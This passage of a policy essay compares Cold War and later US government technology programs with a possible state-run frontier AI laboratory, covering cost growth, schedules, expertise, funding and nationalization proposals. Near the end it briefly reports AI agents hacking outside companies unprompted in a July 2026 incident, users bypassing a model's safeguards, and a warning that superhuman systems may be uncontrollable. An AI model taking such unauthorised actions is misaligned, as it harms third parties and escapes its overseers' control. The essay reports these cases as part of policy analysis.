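RAND's *Extreme Cost Growth* (Lorell, Leonard and Doll, 2015) examined six Air Force programs with very large cost growth and found that five had entered full development with immature technology and parts that were hard to integrate. *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* (Lorell, Payne and Mehta, 2017), also from RAND, looked for the same faults in four programs with low cost growth and found few of them. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence than a study of successes alone. But the programs with low cost growth were mostly smaller and simpler, so it is hard to tell whether they did well because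 they were better prepared or because the work was easier.

A broader version of this explanation is that the Cold War programs came at a lucky time. Lofgren (2018), in *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation*, quotes the economist Frederic Scherer, who thought that revolutions in weapons had been concentrated in the 1940s and 1950s and that the programs of the 1960s were left with "small but stubborn technical problems". Lucky timing may help to explain Polaris, but it does not explain why Navaho and the nuclear aircraft failed in the same years, or why ARPANET and GPS succeeded later.

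Most of the successes used some unproven technology, but their engineers had only a few major unknowns to solve at once. They often started with a modest version, such as a shorter-range Polaris or a four-site ARPANET. The National Academies study describes the same approach in the F-16 fighter, which entered service as a basic aircraft and gained new abilities in later versions. ILLIAC IV and Strategic Computing instead needed several advances at the same time.

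Overlapping the stages of a program seems a less reliable warning sign. Strategic Computing suffered because work on its demonstrations began before the components existed, but Warp Speed saved months by making vaccines during trials. CNA, a nonprofit research organisation, found no strong, consistent relationship between overlap and cost growth in weapons programs. In one comparison, programs that had planned little overlap did worse.

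### Parallel options

The Commission on Government Procurement (1972) warned against choosing a single design early. If the need remains urgent and there is no alternative, the government must keep paying for delays and poor performance, and it has no rival project to judge the work against. This describes OCX well, at least until the Air Force improved the old control system.

Polaris, GPS, Warp Speed and COTS all benefited from backups or competing suppliers. These are helpful but not essential, since ARPANET used one builder for its switching computers and NASA had one laboratory write the Apollo guidance software. Having alternatives may even make an individual program more likely to fail, because the government can cancel it more easily, as it did with Skybolt.

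### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

GPS succeeded without a protected budget, and Apollo succeeded without a small team or fixed requirements, so none of these conditions is necessary. Even together, the four usual conditions do not guarantee success if ILLIAC IV met them all. Mature technology does not guarantee it either. Rocketplane Kistler's rocket was further along than SpaceX's, but the company ran out of money.

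Partly proven technology, a government team that can judge the work and a senior protector remain possible necessary conditions. Six successes are too few to confirm them. Suppose ten of the 14 programs had some condition that made no difference to the result. The chance that all six successes would be among those ten is:

(10/14) × (9/13) × (8/12) × (7/11) × (6/10) × (5/9) ≈ 7%

That evidence is weaker than it looks because people have tried nine explanations, counting the four usual conditions and the five rivals. If nine irrelevant and independent conditions each had a 7% chance of fitting every success, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.93⁹, or about 48%. Combinations are even harder to test, because nine yes-or-no conditions can combine in 512 ways.

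Studies of larger samples have not established which conditions separate successes from failures. Shenhar, Tishler and colleagues write in *Refining the search for project success factors* that many studies have failed to produce conclusive evidence or agreement about why projects succeed, partly because researchers often treat all projects as alike. McNicol reached a similar view after examining 123 weapons programs. He thought researchers had a fairly good understanding of the 15 programs whose unit costs had more than doubled, but not of the 95 with smaller increases. The number of unrealistic elements in a program's plan did not predict its cost growth. He suggested that the size of each error, or particular combinations of errors, might matter more, but nobody had tested either idea.

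Most of the American studies also measure whether a program kept to its plan, which is only one meaning of success. GPS would do badly by that measure, and a weapon nobody needed would do well if it was delivered on time and within budget.

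## Has American state capacity for technology declined since the Cold War?

The American government's ability to build technology has declined most clearly in expertise, because it employs or pays for a much smaller share of the country's engineering than it did during Apollo. Federal research spending has nearly doubled in real terms since the 1960s, though it has shrunk as a share of the economy. Cost overruns have not become worse, but the most expensive weapons take longer to arrive.

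### Spending on research

In 1964 the federal government paid for research and development (R&D) worth 1.86% of GDP, the highest share since records began in 1953. That was 67% of all American R&D, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) by NCSES, a federal statistics office. The latest estimate, for 2024, is 0.63% of GDP, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). In the table, the shares of all US R&D are calculated from NCSES data, and the dollar amounts are in 2017 prices.

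| Year | Federal R&D as a share of GDP | Federal share of all US R&D | Federal R&D | Part of it done by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.82% | 57% | $25 billion | $14 billion |
| 1964 | 1.86% | 67% | $78 billion | $45 billion |
| 1974 | 1.12% | 52% | $68 billion | $30 billion |
| 1987 | 1.21% | 47% | $110 billion | $54 billion |
| 2000 | 0.66% | 25% | $92 billion | $24 billion |
| 2024 | 0.63% | 19% | $148 billion | $28 billion |

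Two-thirds of the fall relative to GDP had happened by 1978, long before the Cold War ended. Measuring from 1964 also makes the decline look as large as possible, because Apollo was then near its height. When the Polaris office opened in 1955, government spending relative to GDP was not far above today's level, and real spending was about a sixth of today's. Low spending relative to GDP did not prevent Polaris from succeeding.

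Much of the fall in the federal share of national R&D came from the growth of business research, which rose from 0.86% of GDP in 1964 to 2.54% in 2024. If business and other non-federal research had stayed at its 1964 share of GDP, the government would still fund about 40% of the total.

A better argument for decline is that federal R&D money has shifted from companies toward universities. Adjusted for inflation, federal R&D carried out by companies fell by more than a third between 1964 and 2024, while the amount carried out by universities rose from $6 billion to $46 billion. This matters because companies built most of Polaris, Apollo and GPS. But R&D figures leave out most of what the government pays for finished products and services, such as NASA's cargo flights, and buying these is now one of the main ways it supports new technology.

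ITIF (2026), a think tank that studies innovation policy, gives different figures for the federal decline, from 0.62% of GDP in 1964 to 0.28% in 2024. These are close to the NCSES figures for research done in government laboratories and federally funded research centres, so they seem to cover only the work done there and not all government spending on research.

### How long weapons take

The best-known evidence that the government has become slower comes from two defence analysts, Bill Greenwalt and Dan Patt, who measured the time from a new idea for a weapon to its first use by the armed forces. According to the Hudson Institute, which published their study, this averaged about five years for ships and aircraft before the early 1960s and has grown steadily since, to more than ten years for new weapons. Greenwalt (2021), in *Competing in Time*, added that the Pentagon needs seven years of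 decisions to start a program, and that the F-35 fighter then took another 21 years to enter service.

Comparisons of development time depend heavily on when a program is said to begin and end. Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, said the F-18 fighter had taken 11 years, in an interview quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Did the 5000-series lead to longer cycle time for aircraft development?* (2021). Another published table gave five years, but Acquisition Talk's *How to rejuvenate speed in the aerospace and defense sector* (2022) criticised that table and counted eight, from 1975 to 1983. Aircraft can also enter service before they are finished. The F-111 officially entered service in 1967, after about six years, but engineers spent several more years correcting its defects.

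Other studies reach very different results:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson Institute | New concept to first use | About 5 years before the early 1960s, more than 10 now |
| Tate (2016), in *Acquisition Cycle Time* | Program start to first use, about 100 programs | Median of about 8 years, with no trend since the late 1980s |
| Antón (2026), in *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability* | Formal approval to first use, 128 programs | Average of 8.1 years for programs begun before 2010, 5.1 years for later ones |
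| GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) | Time to deliver a capability, current major programs | Average of more than 12 years, and rising |

Antón's result is encouraging, but he left out programs that had not yet entered service, which makes recent ones look faster than they are. Suppose ten programs start in 2018, and half take five years while the other half take twelve. A study using data from 2025 would include only the faster half and report an average of five years, although the true average is 8.5. Antón also warned that the newer programs may have been simpler.

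GAO's average probably errs the other way, overstating how long programs take, because slow programs remain in the count for more years. Suppose one 5-year program and one 15-year program begin every year. At any moment, 5 of the shorter programs and 15 of the longer ones will be under way. Those 20 programs average 12.5 years, but the programs that start each year average only 10.

Tate's study suggests why people believe everything has slowed down. The typical program took no longer than before, but those with the largest procurement budgets took longer, and they receive the most attention from Congress and the press. His data begin too late to test the claim about the 1950s. Together, the studies make it likely that major weapons take longer than they did in the early Cold War, but they do not show a general slowdown since the late 1980s.

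Since the late 2010s, the Pentagon has tried to reverse the trend by putting some programs on a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to take no more than five years. The shorter schedule did not remove the technical problems that had delayed earlier weapons. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, and that programs had been ending without producing anything the forces could use.

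### Whether costs overrun more

The long record on cost growth gives less support to the idea that state capacity has declined. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* (McNicol, 2022) compared 156 completed programs by whether defence money was scarce or plentiful when they began full development.

| Programs begun in | Average growth in unit cost when money was scarce | When money was plentiful |
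|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

Average growth was lower in the second period under both conditions. McNicol did not credit this to the reforms that followed Packard's, which again made no significant difference in his analysis.

Other studies have also found little change in cost overruns. Christensen, Searle and Vickery, in *The Impact of the Packard Commission's Recommendations on Reducing Cost Overruns*, cite a study of 197 programs whose costs grew by an average of 20%, with no significant change between 1960 and 1990. According to DefenceTalk, RAND found average growth of 46% for completed programs and no significant improvement in development costs over three decades. The averages differ because the studies used different samples and methods, but neither found that overruns were getting worse.

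These series are incomplete for recent years. McNicol noted in 2018 that five programs approved in the late 1990s had very high cost growth, and that his statistics omitted four of them because they were still unfinished. His data also stop with programs begun in 2009, a year before the OCX contract. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's costliest programs have wasted billions of dollars since 1990, often without delivering anything usable. This is a serious criticism of current management, but it does not show that managers in the 1950s and 1960s were better. Overruns were at least as bad then, and the government abandoned several expensive weapons.

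### The Space Launch System and Artemis

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the large rocket for the Artemis program to return astronauts to the Moon, is stronger evidence of decline. A 2010 law required NASA to have the rocket working by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022, without a crew. The Saturn V, Apollo's Moon rocket, first flew in November 1967, less than six years after its approval in January 1962. The SLS carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, but no Artemis crew has landed yet. In 2019 the government set a target of 2024 for the landing, and a presidential order of December 2025 moved it to 2028.

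NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four Artemis missions would cost $4.1 billion to build and launch, not counting development. In 2023, the inspector general found that the contracts for the rocket's engines and boosters had grown by about $6 billion and fallen more than six years behind the original plan.

SLS complicates the view that mature technology leads to success, because it shows that parts that have worked in one system are not necessarily mature in another. Its main engines and boosters came from the space shuttle, and NASA expected them to save time and money. The inspector general found that updating the old parts and fitting them into a new rocket was much more complicated than NASA assumed.

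Congress shares the blame because in 2010 it required NASA by law to use existing shuttle contracts and staff where practicable, which protected jobs but limited the agency's choice of design. Cohen and Noll found a similar pattern in the civilian projects they studied.

NASA's smaller budget explains part of the difference from Apollo. The agency now gets less than 0.5% of the federal budget, far below its peak share in the 1960s, so it could not have matched Apollo's pace even with equally good management. But the smaller budget does not explain why the work cost so much more than NASA had planned.

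### Who has the expertise

According to CSBA, a defence research institute, US government arsenals made almost all of the Army's ordnance and a good share of the Navy's ordnance and ships from 1812 until the Second World War (CSBA, 2011). Production moved to private companies when the arsenals could not meet wartime demand. By the time of Polaris and Apollo, the government relied heavily on contractors. In 1965, about 377,000 people worked for NASA's contractors and about 34,000 for NASA itself.

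The government already depended on contractors in the 1960s, so that dependence cannot by itself explain a decline since then. It matters more whether the government keeps enough engineers to judge the contractors' work, as Tindall did on Apollo. No single data series measures this, but several figures point to a loss.

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2000 that the department's acquisition workforce had fallen from about 460,000 in 1990 to 231,000 in 1999, while the number of purchases rose by about 12%. Many of these workers were not engineers. The Pentagon later rebuilt part of this workforce, which grew from about 126,000 in 2008 to 153,000 in 2015, but these figures use a narrower definition and cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

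The government has also lost influence over engineers it does not employ. Federal money paid for about 55% of the research that companies carried out in 1964 and less than 5% in 2024, according to a rough calculation from NCSES data. Federal funding for this work fell from about 1.06% of GDP to about 0.12%, while business spending on its own research rose from 0.86% to 2.54%. An engineer at an American company in 1964 was quite likely to be working on a government project, but few are today. The percentages are approximate because some business money goes to universities, but that cannot explain so large a change.

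Federal pay limits make it harder for agencies to hire such people back. The main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 a year in 2025, well below what leading technology companies offer experienced engineers. The government can get around the limit through special hiring powers at DARPA and some other agencies, and through nonprofit research centres that do not use the federal scale, such as the Aerospace Corporation, which supported the first GPS office.

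The losses accelerated in 2025, when the government offered most civilian employees several months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. NASA expected to lose nearly 4,000 people, about a fifth of its staff, through this offer and other departures. The government also closed 18F, a small team of software specialists who helped agencies build and buy digital services. In GAO's 2026 assessment, most weapons programs reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most had not replaced the staff who left. GAO found that these problems were slowing deliveries, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

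The government made these cuts while also trying to work faster. An executive order of April 2025 told the Pentagon to simplify its rules for buying weapons, and in November the department announced a plan to deliver them sooner and give its acquisition staff more freedom. In December the government started the US Tech Force to bring roughly 1,000 technologists into agencies for two years. It is too early to judge the results. Simpler rules leave more to program managers' judgment, so they work best when the managers are experienced, and the departures have left fewer experienced people.

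### Budgeting rules since McNamara

Greenwalt and Patt blame the slowdown mainly on the budgeting system that McNamara introduced in 1961. The armed services predict their needs, arrange their programs into a multiyear plan, and turn part of it into a budget request for Congress. According to the Hudson Institute, a promising new idea typically waits more than two years to enter the budget. Herzfeld, by contrast, could give Taylor $1 million for ARPANET after a short meeting. McNamara's system also funds research, production and operations separately, which makes it hard to keep improving a product once it is in use.

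The history of individual aircraft gives this explanation some support. Acquisition Talk points out that the A-10, F-16 and F-117, all fairly quick successes, came from outside the normal process. Lofgren (2018) also cites an early complaint about delay, the journalist Hanson Baldwin's article "Slow-Down in the Pentagon", from January 1965. Four years is a short time for a budgeting system to have such an effect, so Baldwin's complaint could mean that the damage was quick or that people always think the previous decade was faster.

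But the case against McNamara's system is incomplete. GPS began and survived under it. Tate found no slowdown in the typical program after the late 1980s, although the system remained in place. Oversight also has benefits that don't show up in a study of speed, such as the drop in extreme overruns after Packard's reforms. Some of the extra time may have gone into making better estimates.

### Procedure and lawsuits

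In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America and helped set up the US Digital Service, argues that officials are judged on whether they followed the correct procedure, which gives them little reason to question a requirement that makes no sense. In one of her examples, OCX had to include an enterprise service bus, a kind of software for connecting systems, though engineers thought a much simpler method would have moved the data faster. She traces the requirement to general guidance that successive offices had treated as binding.

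Pahlka has direct experience of government software, and her examples show how a sensible rule can become harmful as it passes through an organisation. But they are mostly cases of failure or rescue, so we cannot use them to estimate how often procedure is the main cause of failure. OCX also had many problems that removing one component would not have fixed.

Roads provide better statistical evidence. In *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), the economists Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that the real cost of building a mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Higher wages and material prices explained little of the increase. Rising incomes and house prices could account for about half of it, perhaps because richer residents demanded more expensive routes and features. The increase also coincided with the growth of what Brooks and Liscow call "citizen voice",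 the power of local people to influence or block construction. Environmental laws and court decisions of the late 1960s and early 1970s made it easier to sue.

Highways suit this kind of study because they changed less than missiles or computers did, but that also makes the result only indirect evidence about advanced technology. Few residents have grounds to sue over a missile's guidance software, as they might over a highway that runs through thousands of people's neighbourhoods. Technology programs more often face legal challenges from rival companies, and these can be useful, as SpaceX's protest over the Kistler contract was.

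### Fewer companies and fewer projects

The defence industry became much more concentrated after the Cold War. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of large aerospace and defence prime contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. With fewer bidders, the department has less bargaining power and fewer alternatives when a project goes wrong.

Engineers also get less practice. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power research group, reports that the Air Force fielded six new fighters in the 1950s but has had only one new program a decade since the 1980s. An engineer in the 1950s could work on several aircraft in ten years and learn from the mistakes in each, while someone who joins a 20-year program today may finish only one or two in a career.

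Consolidation cannot explain the whole decline in speed, because Greenwalt and Patt say the decline began in the 1960s, about 30 years before most of the mergers. Consolidation may also be partly a result of having fewer projects, since companies merged when there was not enough work for all of them. NASA's cargo program showed that the government can bring in a new supplier if it offers a large enough market.

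### Harder systems

Defenders of the modern Pentagon reply that its engineers have harder jobs. Tate found that programs with more formal requirements took longer, at least when defence budgets were growing. He also described research on NASA's space probes, which found that more complex probes needed more time and that nearly all the failures were probes NASA had tried to build too quickly for their complexity. On this evidence, some long schedules are realistic, and shortening them would have caused more failures.

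Complexity also affects costs in a way that studies of overruns do not measure. A new destroyer can meet its budget exactly and still cost far more than the one it replaces, so a country could predict costs accurately and still be able to afford less and less. McNicol lists greater capability and more software among the likely reasons for these higher costs, along with less competition and higher indirect costs.

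The government chooses much of this complexity, however, so harder requirements are a fairer defence of the engineers who have to meet them than of the officials who set them. The Mitchell Institute describes how planners ask one aircraft to do several jobs, which makes it so expensive that they can buy only a few, and then ask each of those few to do even more. The F-16 avoided this by starting as a basic aircraft.

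### Differences within the same agency

A general decline should affect most of government, but recent results differ widely even within one agency. NASA's commercial cargo program succeeded while the agency was developing SLS under many of the same pay and hiring rules. The Air Force struggled with OCX, the new GPS control system, while it successfully upgraded the old one. Warp Speed succeeded with help from the Pentagon, which GAO has criticised every year for late weapons.

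These comparisons are not entirely fair, since a cargo capsule is easier to build than a Moon rocket, and an upgrade is easier than a replacement. They are still evidence against the idea that the government as a whole has lost the ability to complete technology projects. On SLS, Congress influenced the design and NASA paid for most of the contractors' cost overruns. In the cargo program, the companies chose the designs and paid for their own overruns.

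## How a frontier AI laboratory differs from these programs

Frontier AI would be a different kind of job even for a government that had kept all its Cold War expertise, because private companies already build the technology, sell it to the public and employ most of the people who understand it.

### Who invokes the precedents

People who want the government to take charge of AI often cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes both and argues that the comparison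 with nuclear weapons has won out over dozens of others.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by order in November 2025, is much less like a state-run frontier laboratory than officials' comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a scientific platform. In July 2026 the department chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to their models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

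Arguments for government control of the companies themselves spread in 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, clashed over military uses of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reported, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. In June, Trump spoke of making the public a partner in the AI "revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Altman had reportedly suggested a government stake of 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The journalist Spencer Ackerman went furthest, calling in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) for the government to seize the companies without paying for them.

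Other writers prefer civilian precedents. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) want a program modelled on Apollo, which was public and under civilian control. Savage Minds' *Big Tech and Democracy* cites the internet and GPS as public investments that made private companies rich.

By the end of 2026 the companies were asking for limits, but not nationalization. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, noted that the government had passed no new laws since Amodei's first appeal in September.

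### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, but the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and companies operated the plants that made the bomb material. DuPont produced plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide enriched uranium by different methods at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, so the project did not depend on a single process. It cost about $2 billion and tested its first bomb in July 1945. The economist Sebastien Laye, in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), acknowledges the companies' part but stresses that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the whole effort, which nobody does for American AI.

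### The critics

Gibbons accepts one part of the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from AI comes later, when people misuse a model that is already available, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A government that copied the Manhattan Project would therefore still have to decide who may use the result, which Groves never had to do.

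Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, objects to any form of state control, including partial ownership, and prefers broad taxes or general regulation. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition, and that public owners would instead decide politically which firms and technical approaches to support. His argument is stronger against a single national project, since ILLIAC IV shows how an agency can commit itself to one ambitious design, than against a small public stake in several companies that still compete.

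Control may also matter more than ownership. A government with 5% of a company's shares might collect dividends but have no say over its models, while a licensing law could let it block a release without owning anything. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American control will grow in stages. Companies would first report on their models, then need permission for certain uses, and later do classified military work. Seizure would be a last resort after a crisis. In June 2026, an executive order created a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to new models for 30 days before release.

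Partial control is more plausible than a sudden takeover, because the government would get most of what it wants without buying the companies. But partial control works only if officials can judge what the companies tell them, as Tindall could on Apollo.

### No agreed finish line

Anyone could see whether a submarine had launched a missile or an astronaut had walked on the Moon. AGI has no such test, and Laye admits that the term is hard to define. He describes a narrower target that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy used in a forecasting exercise, an AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one. Even this target requires an agreed measure of progress, and a new model can be better in one way and worse in another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model in early December 2026, as intelligent but less useful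 in many ways (*AI #197*).

The Genesis Mission has a goal but no clear point of completion. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, a gain that would be hard to measure. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Darío Gil, the mission's director, and the heads of two national laboratories declined to define success by any single result. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes a more definite-sounding goal, curing cancer before Trump leaves office. But cancer is many diseases, and a cure for one would not settle whether the mission had succeeded.

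ARPANET did well without a precise endpoint, but it was cheap. A laboratory costing many billions a year would be harder to defend in Congress if nobody could say when its work was finished. The Strategic Computing program is the closest cautionary example.

### Knowledge and pay

When NASA needed a guidance system in 1961, it could go to a university laboratory that had already designed one for the Navy. The knowledge behind frontier AI, by contrast, is mostly inside companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that outsiders have a poor understanding of how much progress comes from better data, how much from new training methods and how much from larger models. As late as 2020, OpenAI published detailed information about how it had built GPT-3, but companies now disclose far less. According to Laye, nearly all the leading research teams trace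 their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

This need not rule out a government project, since Polaris also relied on contractors' knowledge. Fist and colleagues think most frontier companies in the United States and China probably know the same general technical facts. If they are right, a public laboratory could learn much of what it needs by hiring from any of several firms.

Hiring those people would be difficult, however. A laboratory run by a contractor, as Los Alamos was, could avoid federal pay limits but could not offer employees shares that may multiply in value.

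A public laboratory devoted to safety might attract researchers who worry about how frontier companies are developing AI, but one meant to beat China probably would not. More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter in 2026 asking the industry to slow down, according to Townhall. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their companies can safely release their most powerful models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

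### Money

Chessen and Martell write that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the same share for the Manhattan Project at its peak, but twice that for NASA at its peak during Apollo. The Apollo figures may differ because one is for a typical year and the other for the most expensive year, and because NASA's budget also covered other work.

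The table compares these figures with some current federal budgets and with Berg and Ho's projection of American spending on AI hardware. The laboratory budget comes from *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* and the Senate figure from FedScoop.

| Spending | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, applied to today's economy | $122 billion |
| NASA's peak share during Apollo, applied to today's economy | $244 billion |
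| Projected US spending on AI hardware, average for the years to 2027 | $230 billion |
| Ten national laboratories of the Office of Science | $9.8 billion |
| Genesis Mission, most that a Senate draft would allow for 2027 | $0.47 billion |

Berg and Ho made the projection in July 2025, so it is only a rough guide. But it implies that companies were already on course to spend nearly as much on hardware, as a share of the economy, as the government spent on NASA at the height of the Moon program. No company in the 1960s would have paid for a Moon landing, whereas companies are already funding AI, so a government laboratory would not be making up for a lack of private money.

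Congress has shown little sign of wanting to match such sums. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, about 1% of the Manhattan Project's equivalent. Gil has also denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Favoured programs can take money from others, as Polaris did.

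A government could, however, do something that competing companies cannot, which is to use most of the country's AI chips for one purpose. Berg and Ho estimated the result by assuming spending of $244 billion a year for three years. They assumed that 80% would go on hardware and that each year's chips would do 30% more computing per dollar. In terms of first-year prices, the hardware would be worth:

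0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $779 billion

Each dollar buys about 22 billion operations a second. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Berg and Ho assumed that the chips would work at 40% of their full speed, and that a simpler number format would double that speed. The total is:

779 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

This is more than 5,000 times the computing they estimate went into GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They thought pooling the companies' existing chips would by itself bring such growth forward by about a year.

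The estimate assumes strong political support and a steady supply of chips, which a war over Taiwan could interrupt. Engineers also need smaller trial runs before each large one, and more money cannot remove all of that delay. Even if the estimate is right, it shows only that a national project could train a very large model, not that the model would be safe or that the project would use the chips well.

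### Speed of change

The Polaris engineers could plan around a missile that would still be useful several years later, but an AI laboratory has to keep up with rivals whose products improve within months. Fist and colleagues report that AI's abilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. A new idea can wait two years to enter the Pentagon's budget. At the first rate, AI's software ability would grow about elevenfold in that time, so a plan could be obsolete before its money arrived.

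The government can act faster in an emergency, as Operation Warp Speed showed, but an AI laboratory would need to sustain that speed for years. The gap in speed between a state laboratory and private companies would shrink if the law slowed every developer. Amodei has suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks.

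### Customers and secrecy

The Navy was the only American customer for Polaris, and it could define what it wanted. A frontier model serves programmers, students, hospitals and armies, and its developer learns from how all of them use it. The leading laboratories are also involved in cloud services, energy contracts and consumer products. A state laboratory that served only the military would lose most of what developers learn from other users, but it would become a large consumer business if it served everybody.

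With GPS, the government partly avoided this choice by supplying one standard signal and leaving private firms to build the receivers. It could similarly supply a model for companies to adapt for their own products. But a GPS signal only gives people their position and the time, whereas a model can help a user write malicious software, so free access for everyone would be much riskier.

Chessen and Martell argue that a secret, military AI project would concentrate power and destroy public trust. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because of its association with weapons. They also think the knowledge behind modern AI has already spread too far to keep secret. Even during the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb designs.

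The companies do need better protection from spies, as Laye points out, and the government has much more experience of providing it. The government could guard model files and vet staff without making all research secret. However, the Cairo Review warns that China may treat any close tie between an American laboratory and the government as preparation for war. A state laboratory would strengthen that suspicion, even if its main purpose was safety.

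### Proving that the product is safe

Regulators have long experience judging vaccine trials, but no test of AI is as trusted. A model that behaves well in every test may still misbehave in a situation nobody tested, or a user may find a way around its safeguards. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked outside companies without being told to.

A government and a laboratory can find it hard to agree even about one model. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because officials believed people could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review notes that no settled procedure existed for deciding who was right.

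A state-run laboratory would have the same difficulty. Public ownership can remove the commercial pressure to release a product, but it does not provide a way to test it. It may also add other pressures, such as the deadline the Navy met with doubtful Polaris warheads. An untested flaw in an AI system used by millions of people could do more damage. Altman and Brockman warned that a system far beyond human understanding might be impossible to control even if its builders had made it perfectly obedient.

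### What companies will not do

Despite these differences, the precedents support the claim that the state has repeatedly organised useful work that firms would not undertake. AT&T declined to build a packet network, and no company would have paid for a constellation of navigation satellites and then given the signal away. In each case the public benefit was large, but a private investor could not have collected enough of it to justify the cost.

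Frontier models do not fit this description, because companies are competing to build them, but much of the work around them does. A company that finds a way to make all AI safer helps its rivals as much as itself, so it has less reason than society to pay for the research. Chessen and Martell want public money for safety, for security and for technical approaches that the market neglects. Fist and colleagues would also fund tools for checking whether rivals are keeping an agreement, and technology to help society recover from disruption.

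Slowing down may be the clearest example. A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, even if they would all prefer a slower race. Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. This is a good reason for government to regulate the race, but not to enter it with another laboratory.

### A new government laboratory

Los Alamos is the closest precedent for a new laboratory, with a government sponsor, an outside manager and a staff recruited for one purpose. But it had no private competitor, and the war gave scientists a strong reason to join. A new AI laboratory would start years behind companies that could keep raising their offers to the people it wanted to hire. In the exercise that Laye describes, six professional forecasters and five policy experts were sceptical that the government could directly manage AI development on the Cold War model.

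A laboratory that did not try to build the most powerful model would face fewer of these problems. It could test the companies' models, study safety and train specialists who could later supervise private work. The Naval Research Laboratory played a similarly limited role in GPS, contributing clocks and test satellites without building the whole system. The AI laboratory would still need access to the newest models, which the companies control.

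Some advocates would have the state supply computing power instead of models. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, points to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that took control of the region's hydroelectric power after Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for the government's dam and factories. The comparison works well for power stations and buildings but less well for chips, because chips lose value within a few years while a dam can produce electricity for decades.

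A public laboratory should not be the only judge of its own safety. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974.

### A takeover of the companies

None of the four Cold War programs began with the seizure of a successful industry. The closest parallel is NASA's intervention at MIT in 1966, when the agency left the programmers in place but took control of every change to their software. That worked because NASA and MIT both wanted a Moon landing and MIT had no other customer for the software. An AI company has shareholders, millions of customers and products unrelated to the government.

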